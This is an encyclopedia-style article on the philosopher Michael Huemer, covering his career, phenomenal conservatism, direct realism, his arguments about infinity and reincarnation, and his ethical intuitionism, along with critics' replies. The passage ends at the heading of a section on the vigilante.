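# Michael Huemer: his career, his philosophy and his blog Fake Nous

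## Education, career and the problems he set out to solve

Michael Huemer (born 1969) is an American philosopher and professor at the University of Colorado Boulder. He works on epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and on ethics and political philosophy. Epistemologists know him for phenomenal conservatism, the principle that if something seems true to you, and you have no reason to doubt it, you have some justification for believing it. Others know him for his politics. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called him one of the top theorists of a stateless capitalist society. He also writes for general readers, mostly on his blog, Fake Nous.

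Huemer has spent much of his career arguing against external-world skepticism, the view that we cannot know, or justifiably believe, anything about the world outside our minds. He also returns often to two views he accepts, moral realism and mind-body dualism. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them, and mind-body dualism is the view that the mind is not physical.

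Huemer is both a philosophical anarchist and an anarcho-capitalist. Philosophical anarchists hold that no state has political authority, a supposed special moral status that lets it coerce people in ways no private person may and obliges them to obey. Anarcho-capitalists make a practical proposal, that competing private firms should provide protection and resolve disputes in place of the state. In his lead essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Huemer points out that a philosophical anarchist could still think a minimal state necessary.

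Most of the information about Huemer's student years comes from his own 2021 account, given about thirty years later. His friend, the economist Bryan Caplan, is a second source on his politics at the time.

### Berkeley: Searle, Rand and Caplan

Huemer entered the University of California, Berkeley, without a major in mind. He took an introductory course on the nature of mind because he wanted to find out why consciousness exists. He remembers Richard Wollheim's lectures as far too advanced for the students. The discussion section was better. One week the teaching assistant pretended to be one of the first robotic teaching assistants and asked the class to determine whether she was conscious, which nobody could do. Huemer says he still doesn't know why consciousness exists.

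Huemer's most important teacher was John Searle, a leading philosopher of language and mind, whose classes he credits with most of what he knows about both fields. Searle supervised his honors thesis on the mind-body problem but never had more than a couple of minutes at a time to discuss it. Searle also let him into a graduate seminar on a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, about what makes it true that a person is following one rule when other rules fit everything the person has done so far. Huemer could not see why Searle found this hard. He later concluded that Searle, Kripke and Wittgenstein were all assuming nominalism, the view that only particular things exist and that they share no properties.

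Searle wanted to treat consciousness as real without making it non-physical, but Huemer thought this could not be done. Caplan has posted a series of Huemer's early writings online. He introduced one of them at Econlib (2016) as a critique of Searle's attempt to avoid both dualism and eliminative materialism, the view that mental states such as beliefs do not exist. By his own account, Huemer had been a dualist since childhood, and college did not change his view.

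Another early essay, which won a prize, suggests why the question mattered to him. In the passage that Caplan quotes in *Huemer's "On Liberty and Philosophy"*, Huemer complains that seeing people as physical mechanisms undermines our "respect for human beings and sense of human dignity." This complaint isn't evidence against materialism, though it may be a reason to dislike it. Huemer, who said he wrote the essay in college, stood by its main points but asked Caplan to warn readers that it contained some false statements about the state of the field, including a wrong definition of "rationalism."

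Huemer majored in philosophy because of Ayn Rand, the novelist whose system, Objectivism, combines a defense of capitalism with an ethics of self-interest. He loved philosophy but doubted that it was useful enough, and he was considering physics, psychology and several other subjects. Rand portrayed philosophy as the main force in human history. Huemer now says that she did not really offer evidence for this, and that at twenty he did not think to demand any.

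Rand also changed his politics. He had arrived at Berkeley as "some sort of socialist," partly because of years of high-school debate. A long passage in her *For the New Intellectual* about what happens when people try to live by "from each according to his ability, to each according to his needs" helped turn him into a libertarian. Then Caplan, who was studying economics with a minor in philosophy, introduced him to the work of Murray Rothbard and David Friedman, two economists who had argued that markets could supply law and protection without a state. He and Caplan discussed the idea at length.

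Caplan (2016) published his 1992 correspondence with Huemer, so this part of the story does not depend on Huemer's memory alone. Huemer received his BA that year, according to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. The letters end with what Caplan calls his "ultimately successful effort" to convert Huemer to anarcho-capitalism. "Ultimately" could mean that Huemer converted some time after the last letter.

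Caplan, in turn, names Huemer as the most powerful influence on his mature philosophical outlook in *Intellectual Autobiography of Bryan Caplan*. In the summer of 1992, Huemer talked him out of the doctrine, common among Austrian-school economists, that nobody can assign a numerical probability to a one-off event. Huemer argued that probabilities are just degrees of belief, which we plainly have. Caplan compares Huemer's general position with that of Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher of common sense. On this view, philosophers become skeptics because they set a standard for knowledge that no belief could meet, when in fact some things are evident without proof. For Huemer, these include moral truths, such as that murder is wrong. If Caplan has the timing right, Huemer had worked out much of his later philosophy before he left Berkeley.

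Both of them parted from Rand over morality. Huemer explained the break years later in *Why Ayn Rand?* (Cato Unbound, 2010). He keeps her principle of individual rights, which holds that persons are ends in themselves, so nobody may initiate force or fraud against anyone else. He rejects her ethical egoism, which he thinks contradicts that principle. An egoist holds that only his own welfare should matter to him for its own sake. Other people can then matter to him only as means to that welfare, and the principle forbids treating people merely as means.

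Objectivists usually reply that rational people's interests do not conflict, so violating someone's rights is never, or almost never, in one's interest. Huemer answers that arguments for this are hard to find. He could have added that even if this were true, it would show only that a clever egoist leaves other people alone, which the egoist could do without regarding them as ends in themselves.

Once egoism is gone, individual rights need some other support. Huemer looked for it in moral intuition.

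### Rutgers: why skepticism came first

Ethical intuitionism is the form of moral realism according to which we know some moral truths by intuition, without inferring them from other beliefs. When Huemer first heard of it in college, he thought it was "lame" and rested on "arbitrary" assumptions. On reflection he decided it was simply true, and he says he can no longer really explain what had bothered him.

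Huemer applied to five graduate programs, and only Rutgers accepted him. In his statement of purpose, he had promised to solve the mind-body problem, the problem of induction (what justifies using things we have observed to draw conclusions about things we haven't) and the problem of external-world skepticism. Barry Loewer, the Rutgers philosopher who recruited him, later told him he had found the statement "pretty far out."

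Huemer expected to work on philosophy of mind, which was fashionable at Rutgers, but almost everyone there was a physicalist, holding that the mind is physical. He did not think physicalism was a promising place to start, and he drifted away from the subject. He first met the problem of induction in an undergraduate course, and it took him about a decade to reach the view he set out in the paper "Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic." His dissertation was on skepticism and perception.

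He had also thought of writing the dissertation on ethical intuitionism. Its critics commonly object that trusting our moral intuitions is arbitrary, because we have no independent way to check them and no evidence that they are reliable. Huemer noticed that a skeptic can say the same about the senses. To check whether your eyesight is reliable, you can look again, touch the thing, or ask somebody else, but each of these checks relies on the senses. If the lack of an independent check is enough to discredit moral intuition, it is enough to discredit perception as well. So he decided to refute skepticism in general first and then go on to ethics.

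It is a good reason for the order, but it covers only some of the objections. A critic can grant that perception has no independent check either and still object that people with normal eyesight nearly always agree about whether there is a table in the room, while they often disagree about what is right. An answer to general skepticism does not answer that objection.

Peter Klein, who supervised the dissertation, was then developing infinitism, the theory that a justified belief needs an endless chain of reasons. Huemer's view is nearly the opposite, since he thinks the chain can stop at how things seem. They argued a great deal, and both enjoyed it. Klein later told another philosopher that Huemer had learned nothing from him. Huemer says this is literally false, and thinks Klein meant that Huemer got none of his philosophical views from him. In 2021, Huemer said of the dissertation that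 he was "pretty sure" he had refuted skepticism.

By the time he finished his PhD in 1998, Huemer had published two journal papers, when by his account most new PhDs had none. He counts "Rawls' Problem of Stability" (1996) as his first real publication. It discusses whether a just society could keep its citizens' support over time, a question raised by the political philosopher John Rawls. Howard McGary, who taught at Rutgers, helped him prepare the paper for a journal. Huemer thinks that graduate students either read too little and ignore other people's ideas, or read too much and have too few of their own. He places himself in the first group and says that Rutgers partly corrected this.

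### Colorado

Huemer applied for about 20 jobs and got four interviews, with Colorado, Utah, William and Mary, and UC Davis. They took place at the American Philosophical Association's December meeting, where departments then did their first round of hiring. At the Colorado interview, Michael Tooley kept pressing him about direct realism, the view that perception makes us aware of physical objects themselves, not of mental images from which we infer them. Huemer assumed that Tooley disliked what he was hearing, but by Huemer's account Tooley "loved" him. Only Colorado invited him to visit. When Huemer mentioned this to Tooley, who had picked him up at the airport, Tooley said that the other departments must not have read his writing sample.

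Huemer is the only source for that story, but Tooley was interested in the subject and did disagree with him. Huemer (2001) defended direct realism at length in his first book, *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*. Tooley went through its central chapter in a set of undated course notes, *Michael Huemer's Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*, and rejected one of its two main theses. He argues that the redness a child sees on a tomato is a quality in the child's mind. Adults who know this are, in his view, still aware of that quality and rely on it when they judge that the tomato is red. Tooley concludes that our awareness of physical things is therefore always indirect. He also faults Huemer for not answering Frank Jackson, who had defended this kind of position most fully.

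Huemer went on the job market as he was finishing at Rutgers, so he probably moved to Colorado around 1998, and he has stayed there. He was an associate professor in January 2010, according to the note to his Cato Unbound essay on Rand, and a full professor by the end of the decade. In *Understanding Knowledge* (2022), he says he has been at Colorado for over 20 years and has written more than 70 academic articles, over 30 of them in epistemology.

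He spent 2018-19 as a faculty fellow at Tulane University's Murphy Institute. According to the institute's page, *Michael Huemer*, his project there was legal ethics for anarchists, which is roughly the question of how people who work in the legal system should act if the law has no authority of its own. More recently he has been a faculty fellow of the University of Colorado Boulder's Benson Center for the Study of Western Civilization. According to the center's profile, also titled *Michael Huemer*, he has more than 90 articles and "about twelve" books.

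Huemer has said that he stayed partly because senior jobs are scarce, which makes moving after tenure very hard, and partly because his political views would make it even harder. He doubts that any philosophy department would hire him today, though he has not had to test this.

### Books

Sources give different dates for two of the books. Some lists date *Understanding Knowledge* to 2021, but its copyright page has 2022, and in October 2021 Huemer was still talking about an epistemology textbook he was going to write. The University of Colorado Boulder dates *Dialogues on Ethical Vegetarianism* to 2025, while PhilPeople has 2019, the year it first came out as a book.

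- 2001: *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*, a defense of direct realism against the skeptic.
- 2002: *Epistemology: Contemporary Readings*, an anthology that he edited.
- 2005: *Ethical Intuitionism*, on moral realism and how we know moral truths.
- 2013: *The Problem of Political Authority*, the case against the state's special moral status and for anarcho-capitalism.
- 2016: *Approaching Infinity*, a theory of which kinds of infinity are possible.
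- 2018: *Paradox Lost*, proposed solutions to ten philosophical paradoxes.
- 2019: *Dialogues on Ethical Vegetarianism*, conversations about the ethics of eating meat.
- 2021: *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, a self-published introduction to philosophy.
- 2021: *Justice Before the Law*, on what lawyers, judges and jurors should do when the law is unjust.
- 2022: *Is Political Authority an Illusion?*, a debate with Daniel Layman.
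- 2022: *Understanding Knowledge*, a self-published epistemology textbook.
- 2023: *Can We Know Anything?*, a debate about skepticism with Bryan Frances.
- 2024: *Progressive Myths*, a self-published critique of factual claims that many progressives believe.

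## Theories of knowledge and of infinity

Like Huemer's dissertation, *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* (2001) is about how anyone can know that cups, trees and other people exist when all we have to go on is how things look and feel. His answer depends on phenomenal conservatism, a principle he later extended to every kind of justified belief.

### Phenomenal conservatism

The principle is about seemings, also called appearances. A person has a seeming when something looks true to them, through the senses, memory or thought, before they reason about whether it is. Suppose you walk into a kitchen and see a cup on the table. It seems to you that there is a cup there, and you haven't worked this out from anything else. According to Huemer, you already have some justification for believing it, without first having to show that your eyes are reliable.

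Now suppose you reach for the cup and feel only flat wood, because somebody has painted the cup on the tabletop. You have acquired a defeater, a reason that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. It is a rebutting defeater because it is evidence that there is no cup. Suppose instead that, before you reach out, a friend warns you that the owners love trick paintings. You can no longer rely on how the cup looks, although the warning doesn't show that there is no cup. Huemer calls this kind of reason an undercutting defeater in his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Phenomenal Conservatism*.

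In both cases the cup still looks like a cup. Huemer therefore thinks a seeming can't be a belief, since you can give up the belief while the seeming stays the same. He also denies that it is just an inclination to believe, because people are inclined to believe things for other reasons, such as wanting them to be true.

Huemer has stated the principle in two main ways. In 2001, he wrote that when it seems to a person S as if P, S "thereby has at least prima facie justification for believing that P." In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007), he wrote that S then has "at least some degree of justification" for the belief, as long as there are no defeaters. "Prima facie" already implied the condition about defeaters, but Huemer added "some degree" because a weak and wavering seeming shouldn't be enough for full justification. He also widened the principle to cover justification in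 general, not only beliefs that are justified without being inferred from other beliefs. He thanks his colleague Michael Tooley, who accepts neither version, for making the need for these revisions clear.

The wider version has an awkward consequence. Suppose a man draws a conclusion by a fallacious inference that seems good to him, and he has no reason to suspect it. The principle gives him some justification for the conclusion, even though his evidence does not support it at all. One could avoid this result by returning to the narrower principle, but Huemer has defended accepting that the man's belief is justified. If the man refused to draw the conclusion, he could not explain why, since as far as he can tell nothing is wrong with the inference.

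### Direct realism and the skeptic

A traditional argument for external-world skepticism starts from the claim that we are directly aware only of our own experiences. We would then have to infer everything else from them. But a brain in a vat, fed the right signals, would have the same experiences as you, so it is hard to see how you could infer that a cup you see is real. Huemer rejects that first claim, though most philosophers who have taken a position on perception accept it.

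His alternative is direct realism, on which you are aware of the cup itself. In *A Version of Direct Realism*, a Fake Nous post based on the book, Huemer gives three conditions for being aware of something. You must have a mental state that represents something as actually so, as perceptions and beliefs do but daydreams don't. The thing must exist and at least roughly fit the representation, and the fit must not be an accident. All three conditions hold when you see the cup. Your awareness is direct if it isn't based on being aware of something else. Huemer claims that you are aware of the cup *by* having a visual experience, which doesn't make the experience the thing you are aware of.

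If he is right, you don't have to infer from your experience that there is a cup. Phenomenal conservatism is his account of why you may still believe there is one. It seems to you that there is a cup, and that gives you justification unless you have a defeater. On Huemer's view, the skeptic's point that you might be a brain in a vat isn't a defeater, because the mere possibility of error isn't evidence that you are in error.

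Timothy McGrew, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2002, thought it very good but found the case for directness underdeveloped. He suggested that we may notice the cup first and still depend on our experience, just as a reader notices the meanings of words before the shapes of the letters but depends on some awareness of the shapes. McGrew was also unconvinced by Huemer's main argument against indirect realism, which is that its defenders can't say where mental images are located. If the images occupy a private "phenomenal space," Huemer argues, all places in that space are alike, so nothing physical could determine where in it an image appears. McGrew replied that visual space has an up and a down, and a center that is sharper than the edges.

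In *Phenomenal conservatism and the problem of reflective awareness* (2018), Luca Moretti argues that people can easily lose the justification they get from seemings just by reflecting on those seemings and wondering what causes them, which is what a skeptic asks them to do. He concludes that the principle, even if true, makes sense of our everyday practice but doesn't give us an effective response to skepticism. Huemer would presumably say that wondering about the causes of an experience gives you no evidence that it is misleading.

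### The self-defeat argument

Huemer's most disputed argument for phenomenal conservatism is that anyone who rejects it undermines the rejection. It goes like this:

1. Our beliefs are based on how things seem to us, leaving aside cases such as self-deception and leaps of faith.
2. A belief is justified only if it is based on something that provides justification for it.
3. So if seemings provide no justification, none of our beliefs is justified, including the belief that seemings provide no justification.

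To support the second premise, Huemer imagines Henry, who knows excellent arguments for evolution but stubbornly refuses to accept it until his tarot reader tells him it is true. Henry has good reasons for the belief, but it is still unjustified because he bases it on the tarot reading.

The first premise is that we base our beliefs on how things seem to us. Suppose you see a cat. You would believe in the cat just as firmly if you had the same experience with no cat there, so Huemer says that the cat affects your belief only by making it seem to you that there is a cat. Even a skeptic who refuses to trust the senses does so because some premise of a skeptical argument seems true to that person.

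This shows only that opponents of the principle can't be justified in opposing it. To conclude that the principle is true, Huemer also assumes that something is justified to some extent, which he calls "literally the least we could assume, in any discussion."

One objection is that a belief need not be based on a seeming. Earl Conee points out that we often justifiably believe conclusions that don't seem true in themselves, such as the answer to a long multiplication, because we have inferred them from other things. Huemer replies that the chain of reasoning still begins with premises that seemed true, which is all his argument requires.

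Reliabilists are harder for Huemer to answer. They hold, roughly, that a belief is justified if a reliable method produced it, so they can say that your belief in the cup is based on good eyesight. Huemer answers that if your eyesight became unreliable but everything looked the same, you would believe the same things. He infers that your belief isn't based on reliability. But this doesn't follow unless seeing a cup and hallucinating one are the same basis for a belief, and a critic can say that they are different bases that feel alike. Huemer finds it intuitive that you and the brain in the vat believe in the cup for the same reason, but a reliabilist may not.

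Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that *sensory* seemings justify anything. According to Tooley's course notes, *Michael Huemer's Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*, Huemer himself said in 2001 that universal skepticism refutes itself but skepticism about the external world does not. Laurence BonJour, the critic whom the 2007 paper mainly answers, accepts introspection and intuition as sources of justification but rejects sensory experience. His view might be justified by the seemings he accepts.

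Huemer has two replies. The first is that whatever is supposed to make the favored seemings special must also affect what we believe. For BonJour, an intuition must present its content as necessarily true. But Huemer argues that people believe that 1+2=3 because it seems true, and that they would still believe it if they had no concept of necessity. So on BonJour's view their belief has the wrong basis.

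His second reply is that the line between seemings that justify belief and those that don't must not be arbitrary. As an example of an arbitrary line, he invents a theory on which the only appearance that justifies belief in its content is the appearance that this very theory is true. The theory avoids self-defeat, but nobody should accept it. BonJour does offer a reason for trusting introspection, which is that conscious states contain an infallible awareness of themselves. However, he also admits that people can misdescribe their own states and still be justified. If you mistake your fear for anger, your awareness of fear can hardly justify the belief that you are angry. Huemer says the belief is justified just because it seems to you that you are angry. If a seeming can justify a false belief about your own mind, it should also be able to justify a belief about a cup.

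I think this is a better argument than the self-defeat argument, and it is the one that gets Huemer from logic to cups.

 

Peter Markie suggests that seemings might justify beliefs only under certain background conditions, which the beliefs need not be based on. Similarly, a match lights when struck only if there is oxygen, but we still say it lit because someone struck it. If Markie is right, Huemer can't demand that whatever separates good seemings from bad ones also move us to believe. Mizrahi (2014), in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Self-defeat Arguments*, objects that defenders of rival theories can construct self-defeat arguments of their own, so Huemer's argument doesn't favor his theory. Huemer replies that those arguments are unsound, but Mizrahi denies that this rescues Huemer's argument.

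### Does justification come too cheaply?

BonJour's main complaint is that Huemer gives no reason to think beliefs based on seemings are likely to be true. Huemer answers that BonJour rejects the same demand as question-begging when it is made of intuition. If every source of justification needed a further argument for its reliability, that argument would need one too, and so on forever. Huemer adds that it seems to him that most of what seems true to him is true. This is circular, but he thinks it unfair to ask someone to defend a complete theory of justification without relying on that theory.

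McGrew makes a similar point. Huemer had compared his principle to the presumption of innocence, but McGrew replies that courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, not because defendants are probably innocent. The comparison therefore gives us no reason to think that a seeming is evidence.

Tooley thinks that the principle justifies far too much. In his notes on the fifth chapter of Huemer's *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*, he points out that it seems to many people that there are electrons. The principle would therefore justify them in believing in electrons without inferring this from evidence. He also imagines a god called Jod, who will reveal himself on December 31, 2007, and reward everyone who has died trying to kill infidels. Nobody can have evidence against Jod until that day, so if it seems to Jim that Jod exists, the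 principle implies that Jim is justified in believing it. In Markie's example, someone looks at a walnut tree and it seems to him, out of the blue, that the tree was planted on April 24, 1914.

Huemer accepts that such beliefs could be justified, but says that real people would have defeaters. They know that nobody can tell exactly when a tree was planted by looking at it, that religions conflict, and that people usually adopt the one they were raised in. If we imagine someone who knows none of this, the case becomes so strange that we shouldn't trust our reactions to it. He also says that *some* justification for a belief may not be enough to act on it, especially when that means killing people.

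The problem with that last reply is that the less justification a seeming provides, the weaker Huemer's answer to the skeptic becomes, even though the conclusion about Jim and the walnut tree gets easier to accept. The question was whether we have *enough* justification to believe in the cup, and the 2007 principle guarantees only some.

Seemings that come from wishes or prejudices raise a different problem. The principle doesn't justify believing in an afterlife only because one wants there to be one, since wanting isn't a seeming. But a prejudice can change how things look. In an example from Susanna Siegel, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and without her knowing it, this belief makes his neutral face look angry to her. Under the principle, her experience then gives her justification for the belief that produced it.

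Some defenders say that Jill is irrational but her belief is now rational, and that we are confusing the two. Huemer compares her to someone who has unknowingly caused his own hallucination. If you ate a hallucinogenic mushroom without knowing it, you could still be justified in believing what you seem to see. So causing your own misleading experience doesn't always make you unjustified. But eating a mushroom isn't bad reasoning, and Jill ends up with the same belief she had no right to originally.

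### Infinity and Thomson's lamp

*Approaching Infinity* (2016) is about 17 paradoxes of the infinite. Huemer thinks that there can be infinitely many things and that extensive magnitudes can be infinite, while some philosophers respond to such paradoxes by denying that anything real can be infinite. Extensive magnitudes, such as length, add up over the parts of a thing. Intensive magnitudes, such as temperature, do not, so pouring together two half cups of coffee at 60 degrees doesn't make a cup at 120. Huemer's thesis is that no *natural* intensive magnitude can be infinite. He limits the thesis to natural magnitudes because anyone can invent a quantity, such as one divided by an object's speed, that grows without limit as the object comes to rest.

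Treating the two kinds differently makes some sense. A line is infinitely long if, for any number of meters you name, it has a part longer than that. A temperature has no parts, so an infinite temperature would have to be a single value higher than every number.

The philosopher James Thomson's lamp illustrates the thesis. You switch a lamp on and off, taking half a minute over the first flip, a quarter of a minute over the second, an eighth over the third, and so on. After one minute you have flipped the switch infinitely many times. Is the lamp on or off? It can't be on, because each time you turned it on you then turned it off, and it can't be off for the same sort of reason.

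The trouble with the switch is the speed it would need, not the infinite number of steps. In *Existence Is Evidence of Immortality*, Huemer points out that a dropped ball must cover half the distance to the floor, then half of what remains, and so on, and yet it lands. The ball does this at ordinary speeds, but the switch can't. If it moves one centimeter per flip, its average speed is two centimeters per minute on the first flip, four on the second, and 2ⁿ on the nth. By the 41st flip it would have to move faster than light.

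Each flip has a finite speed, but any switch of finite strength would break at some flip, so a switch that survived them all would have to be infinitely strong. Strength of material is an intensive magnitude, and on Huemer's theory no intensive magnitude can be infinite. Such a switch is therefore impossible, and there is no final state of the lamp to explain.

Even if the lamp's switch moved a shorter distance each time, the bulb would still have to go from dark to fully bright faster and faster, without limit. General relativity appears to predict infinite density inside black holes, which raises the more serious question of why infinite intensive magnitudes should be impossible in principle. Many physicists take this prediction as a sign that the theory breaks down there, which fits Huemer's view, but that is a judgment about physics and doesn't show that infinite density is inconceivable.

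### Existence as evidence of reincarnation

An infinite past would be an infinite extensive magnitude, so Huemer's theory allows it. In the immortality paper, published online in 2019 and in the journal *Noûs* in 2021, he argues that if the past is infinite, you have lived before and will live again.

Huemer argues from the fact that you are alive now that either the past is finite or people can live more than once. If the past were infinite and you could live only once, the probability that your life would fall in this century would be zero. Before considering the evidence, you would have no reason to expect it in this century rather than any earlier one. If the probability were 1% for this century, it would therefore be at least 1% for each earlier century, and the total over 200 centuries would be at least 200%, which is impossible. Any smaller probability above zero would also add up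 to more than 100% over enough centuries.

He illustrates this with two demons. One kidnaps you, flips a coin ten times, and lets you go only if it lands heads every time, a chance of 1 in 1,024. The other does the same with infinitely many flips. If you are released, you can be sure that the first demon had you, because the second had zero probability of releasing you.

Huemer needs a further argument to get from "can live again" to "will live again." By Poincaré's recurrence theorem, a physical system confined to a limited range of states will almost certainly return as close as you like to its present state, infinitely many times. A universe that expands forever may not be confined in this way, but Huemer thinks a universe with an infinite past is probably cyclical or part of a multiverse that keeps producing new universes. If so, someone as similar to you as you like will eventually exist.

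Many people would say that this person is only a copy, but Huemer needs to start with only a nonzero probability that the right sort of similarity would make the person you. Your existence then provides the rest of the evidence. He says that even a physicalist could accept this, by regarding a person as something with gaps in time, much as a suit has a gap in space when the jacket is at the dry cleaner. His later chapter, *Disembodied Souls Are People Too*, uses the argument in a theory on which an immaterial soul makes you the person you are.

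The standard Big Bang theory, on which time began about 14 billion years ago, is the most obvious reason to doubt that the past is infinite. Huemer objects that the theory requires an extraordinarily improbable initial state. If we may postulate such a state without explanation, he says, we might as well suppose that the universe began in 1950, complete with false memories and buried dinosaur bones.

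Critics have mostly challenged Huemer's reasoning about probability. Täljedal (2020), in *A Note on Huemer's Claim to Immortality*, accuses Huemer of treating an infinitely small probability as zero. McCutcheon (2020), in *Existence is not Evidence for Immortality*, argues that merely existing can't count against a hypothesis that predicts observers. Luke Allen (2025), in *Secular Reincarnation*, objects that "I exist now" describes a different event depending on which theory of persons is true, and that Huemer therefore isn't comparing how well the theories predict the same evidence.

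In *Immortal Beauty*, Jäger (2021) grants most of Huemer's premises but argues that Huemer has left out part of the evidence. A lottery, for example, might have 100 tickets and either one winner or ten. The host picks a winning ticket at random and shows you number 34. Ticket 34 was ten times as likely to win if there were ten winners, but the host would then have had only a one-in-ten chance of picking it from among them. You had a 1/100 chance of seeing ticket 34 either way, so you have learned nothing about the number of winners.

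In a universe that lasts 100 centuries, you are ten times as likely to be alive in this particular century if you have ten lives as if you have one. But you also know that this century is *now*, and with ten lives, now could equally have been any of the other nine centuries in which you live, so the two effects cancel out. With an infinite past, the full evidence has probability zero whether you live once or infinitely often, and Jäger concludes that it gives you no reason to favor reincarnation. Jäger also thinks Huemer cannot rely on the mere fact that you are alive now, because you could know that without any evidence and so should not be surprised by it.

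Jäger does think that existence could be evidence of reincarnation in a special case. He adapts a puzzle in which Sleeping Beauty is woken once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with her memory of the first waking erased. "Thirders" say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because tails means more wakings. In Jäger's version, God flips the coin and gives Beauty one life if it lands heads and infinitely many if it lands tails. She knows the arrangement but not the result. If tails gave her *m* lives instead, a thirder should give heads a probability of 1/(*m*+1), which shrinks toward zero as *m* grows. So if the thirders are right, Beauty should be certain that she will live again.

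## Moral intuition and the case against political authority

Huemer extended phenomenal conservatism to morality in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005). Punishing an innocent person seems unjust to nearly everyone, so by that principle we have some justification for believing that it is. In the first part of the book, Huemer tries to refute every competing account of what moral claims are.

### Five theories of morality

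Huemer distinguishes five metaethical theories. Non-cognitivists think that claims like "stealing is wrong" are neither true nor false, and that people who make them are expressing a feeling or telling others what to do. Nihilists think that such claims do state something, but that none of them is true. Subjectivists think that some are true, but that their truth depends on somebody's attitudes. Huemer counts cultural relativists as subjectivists, along with people who think that God's commands make things right. Naturalists and intuitionists both think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, but they disagree about whether the facts behind those claims are really facts of another kind, perhaps about what makes people happy. Naturalists think they are, and intuitionists deny it.

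Huemer argues against non-cognitivism partly on the basis of grammar. People say "I believe that stealing is wrong," but nobody says "I believe hurray for the Dodgers." Caplan doubts that this proves much, because people often phrase cheers as assertions, as in "Dodgers rule!" Huemer replied on Econlib that the grammar is odd because to believe something is to take it to be true, and a cheer can't be true.

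Huemer argues against subjectivists that a society that approved of slavery could be wrong about it. Nihilists have to say that nothing is wrong with torturing a child for fun, and Huemer thinks any argument for this will have a premise that is less obvious than the claim that such torture is wrong.

Huemer most needs to refute the naturalists, since they also believe in objective moral truths. His direct argument against them is that value is radically different from any natural property, and radically different things can't be the same. If a philosopher proposed that the planet Neptune is Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, we would know this was false just from understanding the words.

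Mark Schroeder (2009), in *Huemer's Clarkeanism*, answers that this is either a bad argument or not an argument. Three-dimensional shapes are very different from points and lines, yet we may be able to define them using points, lines and some logic. If "radically different" means something strong enough to rule out a reduction, then Huemer is only reporting that naturalism seems false to him. Water doesn't seem to have smallest parts either. We accept that it is H₂O because this explains so much, and Schroeder thinks we could come to accept a naturalist theory of wrongness for the same reason. It might explain, for example, why two actions can't differ morally unless they differ in some other respect.

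Schroeder otherwise agrees with Huemer that there is objective right and wrong and that we can know about it from how things seem on reflection, and he grants that Huemer is justified in his own view. But Huemer's discussion of naturalism mostly attacks the idea that all moral knowledge comes from observation, which Schroeder doesn't accept. One can evidently be an intuitionist about how we know moral truths and a naturalist about what they are, and Huemer's process of elimination doesn't address that combination. Schroeder also objects to Huemer's claim that his opponents are driven by cynicism, scientism and political correctness. He guesses instead that philosophers avoid intuitionism because it consists of "a lot of 'not's" and leaves them little to do.

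David McNaughton (2006), in a review also titled *Ethical Intuitionism*, points out another gap in the book. Huemer hardly mentions Kant or the modern Kantians, who derive morality from what rational agents must will. McNaughton suspects that Huemer would call them subjectivists, and doubts that they would like being grouped with subjectivists.

### What an intuition is

For Huemer, an intuition is how something seems to you when you think about it, before you reason from anything else. It can be about a general principle, such as that enjoyment is better than suffering, or about a particular case, such as whether you may divert a runaway trolley toward one person to save five. He gives neither kind priority, and any intuition can be outweighed by others.

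McNaughton was already an intuitionist and found the book's central case persuasive, but he would drop the idea that intuitions are separate from beliefs and inclinations to believe. In a familiar illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after you measure them. McNaughton thinks that a wrong answer to a sum, by contrast, stops seeming right once you learn it is wrong, so "it seems right" just meant that you were inclined to believe it. He would say that such an inclination justifies a belief unless contrary evidence turns up.

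Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, gives a good counterexample. It seems obvious that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. But there can't be a set of all sets that aren't members of themselves, because it would be a member of itself if and only if it wasn't. People who know this still find the principle intuitive. McNaughton could reply that they still have some inclination to believe it, and he does allow that a claim can remain attractive after we have rejected it. If he replied that way, it would be hard to see what he and Huemer still disagree about.

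Noah Lemos was more impressed. In a 2008 review in *Mind*, which Huemer's publisher quotes, he said the book might be the best defense of intuitionism since G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903).

### Disagreement and evolution

Many societies have practiced slavery, infanticide or human sacrifice, apparently without thinking it wrong. Their members probably had different intuitions from ours, which suggests that ours come from where and when we were born. Centuries of moral philosophy may not have corrected our intuitions. Sharon Street, a philosopher whom Huemer quotes at length, argues that reflection only tests some value judgments against others. If they were all bad to begin with, we have been "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools."

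Evolution raises a similar worry. Most people think that they owe far more to their own children than to strangers, that loyalty to one's country is a virtue, and that human interests matter vastly more than those of animals. Such beliefs would plausibly have helped our ancestors reproduce whether or not they were true. The same worry doesn't apply to eyesight, which also evolved, because accurate eyesight helps an animal get what it wants, such as safety from predators. Values determine what the animal wants, and natural selection would favor wanting offspring regardless of what is actually good.

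Huemer takes both objections seriously but denies that they lead to skepticism. If there are objective moral truths, people can be wrong about them, so we should expect some intuitions to be mistaken. He proposes to discount the intuitions that culture, self-interest or evolution would have given us anyway, and to rely more on those without such an explanation. He is particularly confident in formal principles, such as the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. He also thinks moral intuition is part of the general ability to reason, not a special moral sense. People use the same ability to do mathematics that never helped their ancestors survive.

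This is a reasonable way to treat unreliable evidence, provided some of the evidence is good. Street argued that we have no independent way to tell whether any of it is. Huemer would say, as he says about the senses, that nobody can check all their sources of belief at once. He says less about how we come to know moral facts through reason, beyond suggesting that it may involve grasping abstract objects. Schroeder agrees that you can trust your eyes without knowing any optics, but he thinks it would be odd to have no interest in optics.

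Some positions fall between Huemer's realism and skepticism. *Ethics and Perception*, a reply to his comparison between intuition and the senses, defends quasi-realism, the view that moral talk begins in our attitudes but that we can still earn the right to call moral claims true. This view is much more believable about cruelty than about tables, so someone who rejects skepticism about tables doesn't have to accept moral realism too.

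### The vigilante

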